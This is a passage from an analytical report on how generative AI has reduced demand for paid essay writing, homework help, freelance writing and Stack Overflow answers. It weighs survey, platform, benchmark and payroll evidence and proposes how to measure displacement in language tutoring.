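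If the average is 2.00 in the first group and 2.09 in the second, the extra statement must be true of about 9% of students, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on the other four. A student who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three statements are true. Someone in the second group who answers "five" reveals that all of them are, so researchers choose four harmless statements that are unlikely to all apply to the same person.

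This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation that a direct question would not have. If individual counts had a standard deviation of 1, a study of 1,000 students would estimate the share who cheat to within about 12 percentage points, which is useless for a rate near 9%. With some 63,000 AI users, about as many as this study had, the margin of error would be less than two points.

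Kapoor's main result is that "at least 9% of students who used AI" cheated with it. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so those who cheated with it were about 6% of everyone surveyed.

The study's other results fit this reading. It found cheating among 7% of monthly users and 26% of daily users, and almost 40% of respondents used AI at least monthly. If people who used AI less than monthly cheated no more than monthly users did, the average rate among those who used it at least monthly would have to be at least 18% for 9% of all students to have cheated. Daily or near-daily users would then have to make up a large part of that group. If the 9% refers only to AI users, the average needs to be only about 10%.

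Chirikov calls the estimate conservative because students had to recognise that they had broken the rules, which vary from one course to the next. List randomization protects students who know they cheated, but it misses those who broke a rule without realising it. The data are also old, and Chirikov said the survey already felt as if it came "from a past life". If students who take up daily use cheat at the same rate as the daily users of 2024, the share who cheat will have grown a great deal since. But he does not know whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

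Students outside science and engineering cheated with AI more than students in those fields. Biology students had a particularly low rate, possibly because their courses gave them fewer assignments that AI could complete. Times Higher Education (2026) warned that a casual reader might infer that there was something unique about the students themselves.

Other surveys produce much higher figures. The Cheat Sheet's *Research* describes a Japanese study in which 9.6% of students admitted cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, but a list experiment put the share at 23.7%. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried? (2025)* surveyed computing students at several institutions, and 51.2% of those at university said they had never used AI inappropriately, which suggests that nearly half had. This figure and the American 9% could both be right, because "inappropriately" covers more than "to cheat" and computing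 assignments suit AI well.

### Whether AI widened the outsourcing of assignments

The 6% of American students who cheated with AI is not comparable with the 15.7% of students who admitted paying for work in Newton's samples from 2014 onwards. Newton's surveys asked students directly whether they had ever paid, while the *Science* study asked about AI, used an indirect method and covered selective American universities. The gap between the two rates reflects these differences as much as any change in behaviour, so it does not show that outsourcing has shrunk.

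The two kinds of cheating also overlap. A student who pays Mary to edit a chatbot's draft has both used AI and paid a third party, so adding the rates would count that student twice.

The evidence of widening is better for groups that paid services hardly reached. In the computing survey, only 25% of high school students said they had never misused AI, compared with 66% at colleges and 51.2% at universities. About 80% of the high school students thought that many or almost all of their classmates used it in ways their teachers would not approve of. Few of these students can have been essay mill customers. Some of the misuse must be minor, such as asking for an explanation when the teacher had banned AI, but unless a very large share of it is, the rate of serious misuse would still exceed any plausible rate of paid cheating.

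Students use AI heavily to produce work as well as to understand it. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed a selective American college where over 80% of students had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. They found high rates of both "augmentation", in which AI works with the student, and "automation", in which it does the work instead, among students who used AI. Automation is a form of outsourcing, but it is not always cheating, since some courses allow it.

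Without AI, many of these students would probably have done the work themselves. Chirikov describes a student who would once have stayed up all night over an assignment and can now generate and submit one in under 30 minutes. If that student would never have paid for an essay, no writer lost an order, although a university would count the misconduct either way.

Lower prices alone do not explain who took up AI. In the *Science* study, low-income students used AI less than others did, although free chatbots should have appealed most to those who could not afford an essay mill if cost had been the main thing keeping students from outsourcing their work. Chirikov worries that the gap will grow as the best models become more expensive. Students with money had more access to paid help before ChatGPT and were also quicker to adopt AI, so some of the heaviest AI users may well be people who would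 otherwise have paid for help. None of these surveys included a question about what students would have done without AI, so they cannot separate those would-be customers from students who would never have paid.

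## What freelance platform studies estimate

Unlike student surveys, freelance marketplaces record what clients order from people. Researchers can count job posts or measure workers' earnings, and compare writing with work that ChatGPT did less well. None of their studies isolates academic writing or tutoring. The closest category is general writing, which mixes ghostwriting and editing with blog posts and product descriptions.

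### Jobs and earnings on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 92,500 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers who offered writing, proofreading or copy-editing with those in other occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the second group.

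These percentages are probably too small. The average freelancer started a job only once every three months, so most monthly counts are zero. Hui and colleagues ran their regressions on a transformed count that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but not near zero, so with this many zeros the results are not true percentages.

Their separate estimates of whether writers found work and how much they found avoid much of this problem. The chance that a writer started a job in a given month fell by about 10% of its earlier level, and writers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply that the number of jobs fell by about 14% (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86). The fall is somewhat smaller if the writers who found nothing would have had only one job that month. The same calculation gives a fall of about 15% in earnings, but the fall among writers who found work is not statistically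 significant.

A strong record did not protect writers, and some estimates suggest that the most successful writers lost more. Hui and colleagues also found losses among designers after image generators such as DALL-E 2 appeared in 2022, so the writers' losses are unlikely to have come from an unrelated change that affected only writing.

### Job posts for writing

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted what clients asked for instead of what workers received. They analysed 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed marketplace, using an algorithm to group the posts by the skills they listed. They then compared three kinds of work they considered prone to automation (writing, software and web development, and engineering) with data entry, audio services and video services.

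Over the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for the automation-prone work fell by 21% relative to the comparison jobs. Writing posts fell most, by 30%, followed by software and web development at 21% and engineering at 10%. Demirci and colleagues estimated the fall in writing posts using four statistical methods, with results ranging from 21% to 32%.

Writing posts fell by about 39%, but the comparison jobs also fell, by about 12%, based on the averages that Demirci and colleagues report.

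Two other findings support AI as the cause of the decline in posts. Google searches that combined "ChatGPT" with a type of work rose most for the categories that lost the most posts. Among clients who posted both before and after the release, automation-prone jobs attracted 8.6% more bids each, relative to the comparison jobs. If posts had declined because clients could no longer find suitable freelancers, bids should have fallen.

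### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) divided more than three million posts from another unnamed marketplace, up to September 2023, into 116 groups of skills. They judged that a non-expert with ChatGPT could match a freelancer in 12 groups, that ChatGPT would at least halve an expert's working time in 59, and that it would make little difference in the remaining 45.

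Posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 24% relative to the 45 groups that ChatGPT hardly affected. Much of that gap opened because the less affected work grew by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues added 17% to −24% and estimated that replaceable posts themselves fell by 7%. They should have multiplied the changes (0.76 × 1.17 ≈ 0.89), which gives a fall of about 11%.

The declines also varied widely by type of writing. Posts for "About us" pages fell by 59% and for property descriptions and similar text by 52%, but blog writing fell by only 20%. Fiction writing and editing showed no significant decline. Jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less fell by about 25%, while the estimates for longer jobs were smaller and not statistically significant.

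More recent data show that the decline in writing continued. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork posts between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. This comparison misses the initial drop because it starts after ChatGPT's release. Content writing's share of Upwork posts then fell 31%, from 1.84% in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% a year later.

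Both companies benefit from the report's main argument that AI is creating new kinds of freelance work, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses in writing. But the report doesn't estimate how much of the decline AI caused, and 20 of the 63 types of work it examined did not fit a simple pattern in which heavy ChatGPT use went with a shrinking share of posts.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Stevens works at Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. The paper follows firms that bought work through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The share of these firms' spending that went to marketplaces fell by 79%, from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that were buying in spring 2022 spent nothing on marketplaces in spring 2025.

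AI cannot have caused all of this decline. Stevens chose firms that were buying in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped when their projects ended. Total marketplace spending began to fall only around the third quarter of 2024, so part of the earlier drop in the marketplaces' share of spending must have come from growth in the firms' other spending.

Stevens also compared firms that had relied heavily on marketplaces with firms that had used them little, and found that the heavy users reduced their spending much more. But heavy users had more spending to cut, and theirs had been unusually high in late 2021, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. Stevens also counts July 2022 as the start of the AI period, five months before ChatGPT's release.

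*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) compares the freelance findings with studies of whole labour markets, which have found limited effects. It warns that a fall in AI-exposed work is hard to interpret if an economic downturn could have caused it. This objection applies more strongly to the later freelance figures, because Chin and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by AI and Stevens had only a weak one.

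### Stack Overflow, where answers were free

Programmers answer each other's questions for free on Stack Overflow. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four other forums between January 2022 and May 2023. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users had difficulty accessing ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT then did badly.

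Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to those forums. The decline averaged 15% over the six months because it grew as more people adopted ChatGPT. Weekly posts on the site fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in that time. Before the release, they had been falling by roughly 7,000 a year, so the same drop would have taken nearly three years.

In *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, Burtch, Lee and Chen compared questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to March 2023 with questions from the same months a year earlier. They concluded that ChatGPT had reduced demand for information on the site. ChatGPT did not exist in the earlier period, so it cannot have affected those questions, but the method assumes that without ChatGPT, activity would have followed the same seasonal pattern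 in both years.

The two studies differ on quality. Burtch and colleagues found that users downvoted more of the answers after ChatGPT's release, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in votes. Both groups found that activity fell, which is the result that matters for homework help.

Stack Overflow is free, so price can't explain why programmers switched to ChatGPT. Speed and convenience must have been enough for many of them. Students who left Chegg gained the same advantages and also saved about $15 a month, which is a reason to expect larger losses at Chegg than at a free site. However, Stack Overflow's losses were not displacement, because nobody lost paid work.

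Homework customers may also resemble the users who left such sites most readily, since a student with a deadline has little reason to care about an online community. Dominik Gutt and Martin Quinn studied Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, in research described by Rotterdam School of Management (2025). Questions from casual users fell by about 18%, a larger drop than among frequent users, and the questions casual users still asked were more complex. Gutt and Quinn suggest that casual users mainly want quick answers, whereas committed users may value the community.

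### How the losses compare with Chegg's and the essay mills'

The table lists the early estimates alongside changes in the academic trade over roughly the same period. The last column shows how much each measure fell, whatever the cause.

| Source | Measure | Data end | Fall relative to comparison group | Fall in the measure itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per Upwork writer | April 2023 | about 14% | — |
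| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow posts | May 2023 | 25% | 33% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing job posts | July 2023 | 30% | 39% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts ChatGPT could replace | September 2023 | 24% | 11% |
| Chegg | Subscribers | June 2023 | — | 9% |
| PropellerAds | Essay-mill orders | December 2023 | — | 30% to 40% |
| UNSW | Proven contract cheating cases | December 2023 | — | 11% |

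In the first year, freelance writing shrank about as much as essay mills reportedly did, and far more than Chegg. This similarity lends some support to the reports of lost essay orders, which are weak evidence alone. The 86% fall in orders through one marketer's website looks exceptional by comparison.

Chegg's loss was smaller partly because subscriber counts lag behind sign-ups, whereas job posts have no such lag. If 10% of subscribers leave each month, a 30% fall in sign-ups reduces the total by only 14% after six months. Chegg could therefore have been losing new customers nearly as fast as freelance writers were, even though its subscriber count had fallen less.

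By the first half of 2026, homework help appears to have been declining faster than content writing, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Content writing's share of Upwork posts fell by 31% in the year to that half, while Chegg's academic revenue fell by about 59%. These are different measures, and the number of writing posts fell by more than 31% if Upwork's total also shrank, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a real difference.

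The type of work may explain part of this. A homework question usually has a known answer, and an expert at Chegg had about two hours to supply it. Teutloff and colleagues found that losses were concentrated in short jobs and the most generic kinds of text. A business may need a writer to interview its staff or learn its products, which makes the job harder to hand to a chatbot.

Chegg's buyers also differ from those who hire freelancers. Chegg has to replace customers who graduate with students who may have used AI since school, while a firm can keep hiring a writer it already knows. AI Overviews may also have left Chegg with fewer new customers from 2024 onward.

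Customers' demand for quality probably protects essay writers from AI more than it protects homework experts. A student can often check a numerical answer, and many would accept a few mistakes if the solution were free. But an essay that reads like AI can lead to a misconduct case. Businesses face no such penalty for publishing AI text, though they may care more about its quality because their customers will read it.

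### When AI also affects the comparison group

Hui and colleagues compared writers with freelancers in all other occupations, including programmers, whose work ChatGPT could also partly do. Demirci and colleagues found a 21% relative fall in software and web job posts, so AI had probably reduced work in Hui's comparison group. If AI cut that group's jobs by 5%, the true loss for writers would be about 18% rather than 14%.

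Demirci and colleagues chose safer but imperfect comparison jobs. Data entry posts fell by about 21%, while audio and video posts each fell by about 7%. If AI caused the larger fall in data entry, data entry does not belong in the comparison. Without it, the relative fall in writing would be about 34%. However, Demirci and colleagues found almost no Google searches connecting ChatGPT with data entry, so a large effect of AI on data entry is less likely.

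In later research, comparing writing with video could cause the opposite error and make writing's losses look too large, because AI may be creating video work. Chin and colleagues found that video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to Upwork as a whole between early 2023 and early 2025, and that AI-related posts were increasingly for video production. This was much less of a problem for Demirci and colleagues, whose data end in July 2023, when AI video tools were still rudimentary.

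Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat their 25% estimate for Stack Overflow as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison forums must have used ChatGPT too. The mathematics forums would be a poor comparison today, since AI has become much better at mathematics.

Estimates also depend on whether a study uses absolute numbers or percentages. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) studied 1.8 million posts on Freelancer.com and estimated that ChatGPT's release added about 750 AI-related posts a day. The average number of AI-related posts rose only from 15 to 29 a day. Almost all of the other 736 reflects a fall in the comparison group, ordinary posts, from about 2,600 a day to fewer than 1,900.

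Their calculation assumes that without ChatGPT, AI-related posts would also have fallen by more than 700 a day, which is impossible for a category that started at 15. It makes more sense to compare percentages. AI-related posts rose by 89%, while other posts fell by nearly 30%. Demirci, Teutloff and their colleagues avoided this error by using logarithms, which compare proportional changes.

### Writers who change trades

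Freelancers who lose writing work can offer other services. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) describes research by Jing Liu and colleagues in which many text-based freelancers began bidding for programming jobs because ChatGPT made coding easier. Chin and colleagues cite other research which found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports in its summary of these studies that some workers left their platform altogether.

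Such moves affect studies of workers more than studies of job posts. For example, 1,000 writers might share 1,000 jobs a month. If AI takes over 300 of those jobs and 300 writers leave, a researcher who follows only the remaining 700 writers will find no fall in jobs per writer, while one who counts posts will find a 30% fall. This may explain part of the difference between the 14% fall in jobs per writer and the 30% fall in writing posts.

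This problem especially affected Hui and colleagues because they collected freelancers' profiles only once, in April 2023. They could not see accounts that had closed by then. If a writer had started advertising as a virtual assistant, they would classify that person as a virtual assistant for the whole period and count the lost writing jobs as losses in the comparison group. They also left out freelancers who offered services in more than one occupation, about 15% of the total, and this group may have included many writers trying a new trade.

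Freelancers who switch to another kind of work can also lower earnings there. Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi in fields such as writing, transcription, virtual assistance and software. They reported stronger competition, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of that competition came from displaced writers. If much of it did, studies that compare writers with other freelancers will understate AI's effect.

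Counting posts avoids most of these problems, but clients can change categories too. A company that once advertised for a blog writer may now advertise for someone to run a social-media campaign and write the text with AI. The data would then show one fewer writing post, even though someone is still paid to do some writing. Chin and colleagues found that social-media campaigns made up a growing share of AI-related work.

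### Work that leaves the platform

A missing job post does not prove that AI did the work, because the client may have hired a freelancer directly, used another marketplace or given the task to an employee. Hui and colleagues cite 2017 research suggesting that freelancers rarely use several platforms and that clients do not easily switch between online and offline hiring. But that research predates ChatGPT, and an employee with a chatbot may now be a much better substitute for a freelancer.

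Many clients may have moved between marketplaces. Posts on Freelancer.com fell by nearly 30% after ChatGPT's release, but total posts grew on the marketplace that Teutloff and colleagues studied. If clients moved from one site to the other, a study of one marketplace would exaggerate the change in total demand. Comparing writing with other work on the same site avoids this problem only if writing clients were no more likely to move than other clients.

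Stevens reduced this problem by adding up spending on seven marketplaces. The firms that had relied most on these marketplaces cut their spending there by about 15 percentage points of their budgets, relative to the firms that had relied on them least, while their relative spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose by only 0.8 points. Stevens concludes that AI is far cheaper than freelance labour. That may be true, but some of the money cut from marketplace spending could have gone to employees, or to freelancers whom the firms now paid directly.

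Private arrangements are probably even more important in academic writing. The Kenyan writer Chege, for example, worked privately for one student for years. A marketplace that did not handle those orders would have no record of the work, or of its loss if the student had switched to ChatGPT.

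## Measuring displacement while it happens

Most studies of freelance platforms came out a year or more after the work had disappeared. Writers deciding whether to retrain and governments deciding whether to help need answers sooner, so they have to rely on figures that are quicker to collect but less directly related to pay.

### The order in which the indicators moved

The table lists eight indicators in roughly the order in which they changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

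| Indicator | First clear change | Delay | What it misses | False signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' AI use | March 2023 | 3 months | Whether the student would have paid a person | Every user looks like a lost customer |
| Orders | March 2023 | 3 to 4 months | Private deals | The start of term looks like a recovery |
| Writers' earnings | March 2023 | 3 to 4 months | People who have quit | Average pay holds up among those who stay |
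| Searches and visits | Mid-April 2023 at the earliest | 4 to 5 months | Whether visitors buy | A change in Google's rankings looks like lost demand |
| Share prices | May 2023 | 5 months | Private companies and freelancers | Expected losses look like losses that have already happened |
| Layoffs | June 2023 (small), June 2024 (large) | 7 and 19 months | Freelancers | Ordinary cost-cutting looks like automation |
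| Revenue | Late 2024, the first annual fall above 20% | 2 years | Work that the seller automates | Lost textbook sales look like lost homework customers |
| Official statistics | None | Over 4 years so far | Self-employed and overseas workers | No change looks like no loss |

The first four rows could be in the wrong order. The changes came within about two months of each other, and the evidence that orders fell so early comes mostly from a few Kenyan writers who spoke to reporters. The date for searches is based on the assumption that ChatGPT's first users took 20 weeks to change their habits, as Padilla and colleagues found for adopters in general.

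Share prices fell and companies laid off staff before revenue fell steeply, because investors and managers act on what they expect, while revenue still includes payments from customers who signed up long before.

Publication adds further delay. Chegg reported its results for the first quarter of 2023 a month after the quarter ended. UNSW published its 2023 misconduct cases in 2024, and the American survey of workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 came out in 2026. Share prices are available immediately, but most companies in this trade aren't publicly traded.

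Counts of freelance job posts would probably have been the best compromise in 2023, because they are up to date and measure what clients want people to do. Writing posts fell by 30% relative to less exposed work in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, so anyone saving the posts each week could have seen much of the drop by that summer. But the counts would have missed Chegg's experts and most essay mill writers, who got their work through closed systems.

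Pairs of indicators can show where the loss is happening. If visits fall while orders hold steady, AI has probably replaced a site's free material rather than what it sells. Steady clicks with falling orders, as at the marketing agency Lejme, suggest that people still look but fewer buy. If orders hold steady while writers' earnings fall, the seller is either using AI itself or paying less for the same work.

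### ChatGPT use and the school year

AI use changed first, so records of what people ask chatbots might give the earliest warning of displacement. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Tutoring and teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day.

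That share is a poor measure of schoolwork. It includes adults learning for pleasure and probably leaves out many students who asked for an essay, because their requests would be counted as writing, along with work emails.

A category's share of messages can also fall while its use is growing fast. Writing dropped from about 34% of messages to 24% in a year, but the total number of messages grew nearly sixfold over roughly the same period, so the number of writing messages about quadrupled.

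School holidays offer a way to separate students from other users. In June 2023, traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by nearly 10% from the month before, its first decline, according to Similarweb data reported by Futurism. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, suspected that the summer break was the cause. He noted that search interest in ChatGPT was falling while interest in the video game Minecraft rose (Fortune, 2023). Traffic was rising again by mid-September. Fading novelty would explain the June drop equally well, but it would not explain the later rise.

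A much larger drop in 2025 is weaker evidence, though news sites gave it more weight. Futurism reported that use of OpenAI's models fell from an average of 79.6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in May to 36.7 billion in June. By 18 September it was back to 78.3 billion, according to TechRadar. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from its 2.5 million users to many companies' models. They don't include students' use of the ChatGPT app, and one large customer switching to another company's model could change the total.

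The size of the drop is another reason to doubt that students caused it. If every tutoring message had stopped in June, ChatGPT's traffic would have fallen by about 10%, but OpenRouter's fell by 54%. Students send other kinds of messages too, but to explain a drop that large, they would have to account for more than half of all use. Traffic also dipped at weekends, but office workers could explain that as well as students could.

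OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) has since reported that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer, a drop of about 60%. Messages also climb on Sunday evenings, as expected if the work is due on Monday. These figures are much better evidence that students use ChatGPT for school, although they appear in a promotional post and don't distinguish students who want an explanation from those who want something to hand in.

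These message counts are still a poor measure of displacement. In early 2023, students posted about 300,000 new questions a week on Chegg. Assuming ten messages per problem, Americans now take about 46 million problems a week to ChatGPT, roughly 150 times as many. Only a very small share of today's homework messages can therefore be replacing answers that Chegg experts would have written.

The seasonal pattern also can't show whether AI is displacing paid human help, because term time raises demand for both. Both would rise every September even if AI were steadily taking customers from human helpers. Comparing the same week in successive years would be a better test, but OpenAI has not published the weekly data this requires.

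Usage data are therefore most useful as an early warning that a trade is exposed. They stop being useful for this once nearly everyone has adopted AI, as nearly all British undergraduates had by 2025.

### Low test scores and lost essay work

One might also expect tests of what AI can do to give warning of displacement. One of the most realistic is the Remote Labor Index, run by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

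An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version, and the majority decides. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. That figure covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. The record has since risen to 41.3%, the score that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists for the model the company released in November 2026.

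When the best score was 2.5%, Chegg's academic revenue was already falling by more than 40% a year, and Kenyan writers were struggling to find orders. Reading that score as the share of freelance work at risk would have understated the threat to essay writers.

The mismatch arises mainly because the index contains almost none of this work. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have revealed little, and tutoring because it requires contact with the client. These choices are sensible for tracking progress on hard problems, but they mean the score can't be used as an average for all freelance work. If writing makes up a fifth of a market, and AI can do 90% of the writing but only 2.5% of everything else, then AI can do 20% of the work, while an index without writing would show 2.5%.

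The test also sets a higher standard than many students, who may only need something good enough to submit. Evaluators judge whether the AI matched a professional, and the agent has to finish the whole project without help from the client. A student can correct the draft or ask for another. Gizmodo points out that AI can put essay writers out of work without completing any freelance assignments.

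AI's capability also doesn't explain which jobs disappear first. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer, yet small jobs have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was clearly hurting contracts of $500 or less. More than half of the projects in the index cost less than that, and AI still failed most of them. Clients may give small jobs to AI because a mistake does them little harm, even when AI is no better at small jobs than at large ones.

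Test scores also depend on the setup. In 2025 no agent spent more than $30 on a project. For the 2026 results, the testers allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 and 24 hours per project, and added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's drafts. Some of the rise since October 2025 therefore comes from more generous conditions. The testers also can't save time by having AI grade the projects, because an automated judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, whereas human evaluators had passed it on 6.25%.

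Capability tests can also overstate the threat to a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the projects in such tests are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could replace a whole profession. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models earned about 65% of the available marks on the regular tasks of staff at Epoch AI, the research group that employs Brand and Burnham. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two most capable by Epoch's measure, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Capability tests can thus understate the danger to an essay writer while overstating it for someone whose job includes deciding what needs doing.

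### Payrolls and layoff counts

Payroll records come closer to measuring lost work, at least for employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly.

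Between May 2023 and October 2026, companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

The payroll study can detect a drop in hiring, while the layoff count includes only people who lost their jobs. This matters for young workers because a firm that stops recruiting graduates may not have to lay anyone off. The layoff count also depends on the reasons companies give. A firm that overhired may blame AI, and one worried about its reputation may not mention it.

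Neither captures work lost by overseas contractors. ADP's records cover only people on American payrolls. When a student in Ohio stops buying essays from Nairobi, no American employer's payroll changes and no company announces a layoff. Chegg announced about 1,480 job cuts between June 2023 and October 2025. If Goldman included all of them, they would make up less than 1% of its total, which would still exclude the thousands of Indian contractors who answered questions for Chegg.

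Goldman's count leaves out Kenya's academic writers, and the omission could be large. If there were between 10,000 and 35,000 of them and all lost their work, their job losses would equal 5% to 17% of the count. Many wrote only part-time, so the loss in hours would be smaller.

Huxiu observes that clients can stop placing orders with a freelancer without having to dismiss them. The people affected may also have few alternatives. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) describes platform work as a safety net for people who have fallen out of formal employment. Someone who loses an office job and then can't find freelance work may be counted only for the first loss.

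### Whether these markets forecast others

Some observers treat freelancers' early losses as a preview of what will happen to employees. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* argues that economists should look at the workers whom firms can replace most easily. A company can let a freelancer's contract lapse without severance, and freelance work usually comes as a defined task. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, describes a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers suggesting that AI makes skilled and less skilled workers more interchangeable. It comments that the implications seem to extend to employees.

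The displacement of paid homework answers and essays would predict what happens to other work only if the tasks were similar, customers could switch to AI as easily and were as tolerant of errors, and no employer, law or contract could slow the change.

There is reasonable evidence that similar tasks are also being displaced. Huxiu cites an analysis by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including declines of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. These figures have no comparison group, and some clients may have left Upwork for other reasons. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* says that AI has not reduced demand for video editing or illustration, but Upwork earns money when clients hire, so it has an interest in saying so.

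The preview isn't useful for very different tasks. The Irish Times extends the warning to Uber drivers, because Uber expects robotaxis to leave many of them with less work in the long run. That may well happen, but a chatbot's success with essays isn't evidence about how soon a car can drive itself or when a city will allow it.

Switching was unusually easy for students. Someone with a $15 subscription could try ChatGPT for free, compare the answers and cancel the subscription the same evening. A company that replaces a department with AI has to change how its staff work, protect its data and find someone to take responsibility for the results. Even in Ramp's data, many firms that bought freelance work in 2022 were still buying it three years later.

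Tolerance of error varies at least as much. Many students will accept a few mistakes in a free answer, but a structural calculation or a legal contract needs careful checking, and a mistake may harm someone other than the buyer. To displace people in those jobs, AI may have to be far more reliable than it was when it displaced homework experts.

The law worked against paid academic writers. Essay mills were illegal in England and Australia before ChatGPT appeared, their customers risked expulsion, and no union or licensing body defended the writers. By contrast, the law often protects doctors, lawyers and teachers by requiring a qualified person to do their work. The academic trade may therefore have shrunk faster than an unregulated market would have, which makes it an especially poor guide to professions the law protects.

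Paid tutoring directly tests the forecast because it serves many of the same students. Nerdy's membership has shrunk far more slowly than Chegg's academic revenue, so a prediction of demand for weekly tutors based on Chegg's results would have been badly wrong. If Chegg's results are a poor basis for predicting demand for a closely related service, they are unlikely to be a good one for predicting what happens to accountancy or nursing.

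The comparison with employees is also mixed. Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025, according to Huxiu, and their number fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects. This resembles the payroll finding that young workers lost most. But Hui and colleagues found that a strong record did not protect freelance writers, and the research described by UCLA Anderson Review suggests that experience has become less of an advantage. Experience seemed to protect workers on payrolls, perhaps because employers value knowledge of their business that a freelancer's profile cannot show.

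The decline of paid academic help is better evidence of which tasks may be displaced first than of when whole jobs will be. In any occupation, short, self-contained work that the buyer can check is a reasonable place to look for early losses. How quickly those losses spread depends on conditions that students and essay writers hardly faced.

### Data for the next case

Language tutoring would be a good case to study next, because companies already sell AI conversation practice and the main marketplace for human tutors still appears to be growing. Researchers could record a baseline before any decline, which nobody did for essay writing.

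The central quantity is what tutors earn in total:

tutors' earnings = lessons sold × share taught by people × tutors' pay per lesson

Each part can fall for a different reason, and logarithms show how much each contributes to the total decline. In the invented homework service described earlier, sales fell to 40% of their old level, people still did half of the remaining work, and their pay fell to 75% of its old level. The logarithms of these numbers are −0.92, −0.69 and −0.29, which add up to −1.90. Lost sales therefore account for 48% of the decline in earnings, automation by the seller for 37% and lower pay for 15%. None of the companies in this trade has published all three figures.

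A useful data set would need five kinds of record, each starting at least two years before any expected decline so that researchers can compare the same months in different years.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Every lesson sold each month, with its price, whether a person or AI taught it, and whether the buyer was new | Marketplaces | Lost sales, automation and missing new customers |
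| Monthly hours and earnings of a fixed group of tutors, including those who stop | Researchers, with the tutors' consent | Lost income and what people do next |
| Purchases and AI use of a fixed group of learners | Researchers, with the learners' consent | Whether AI replaces lessons or adds practice |
| Weekly AI messages about language practice, by country | AI companies | When learners start to switch |
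| Search appearances, rankings and clicks | Marketplaces | Whether learners search less or Google shows the site less |

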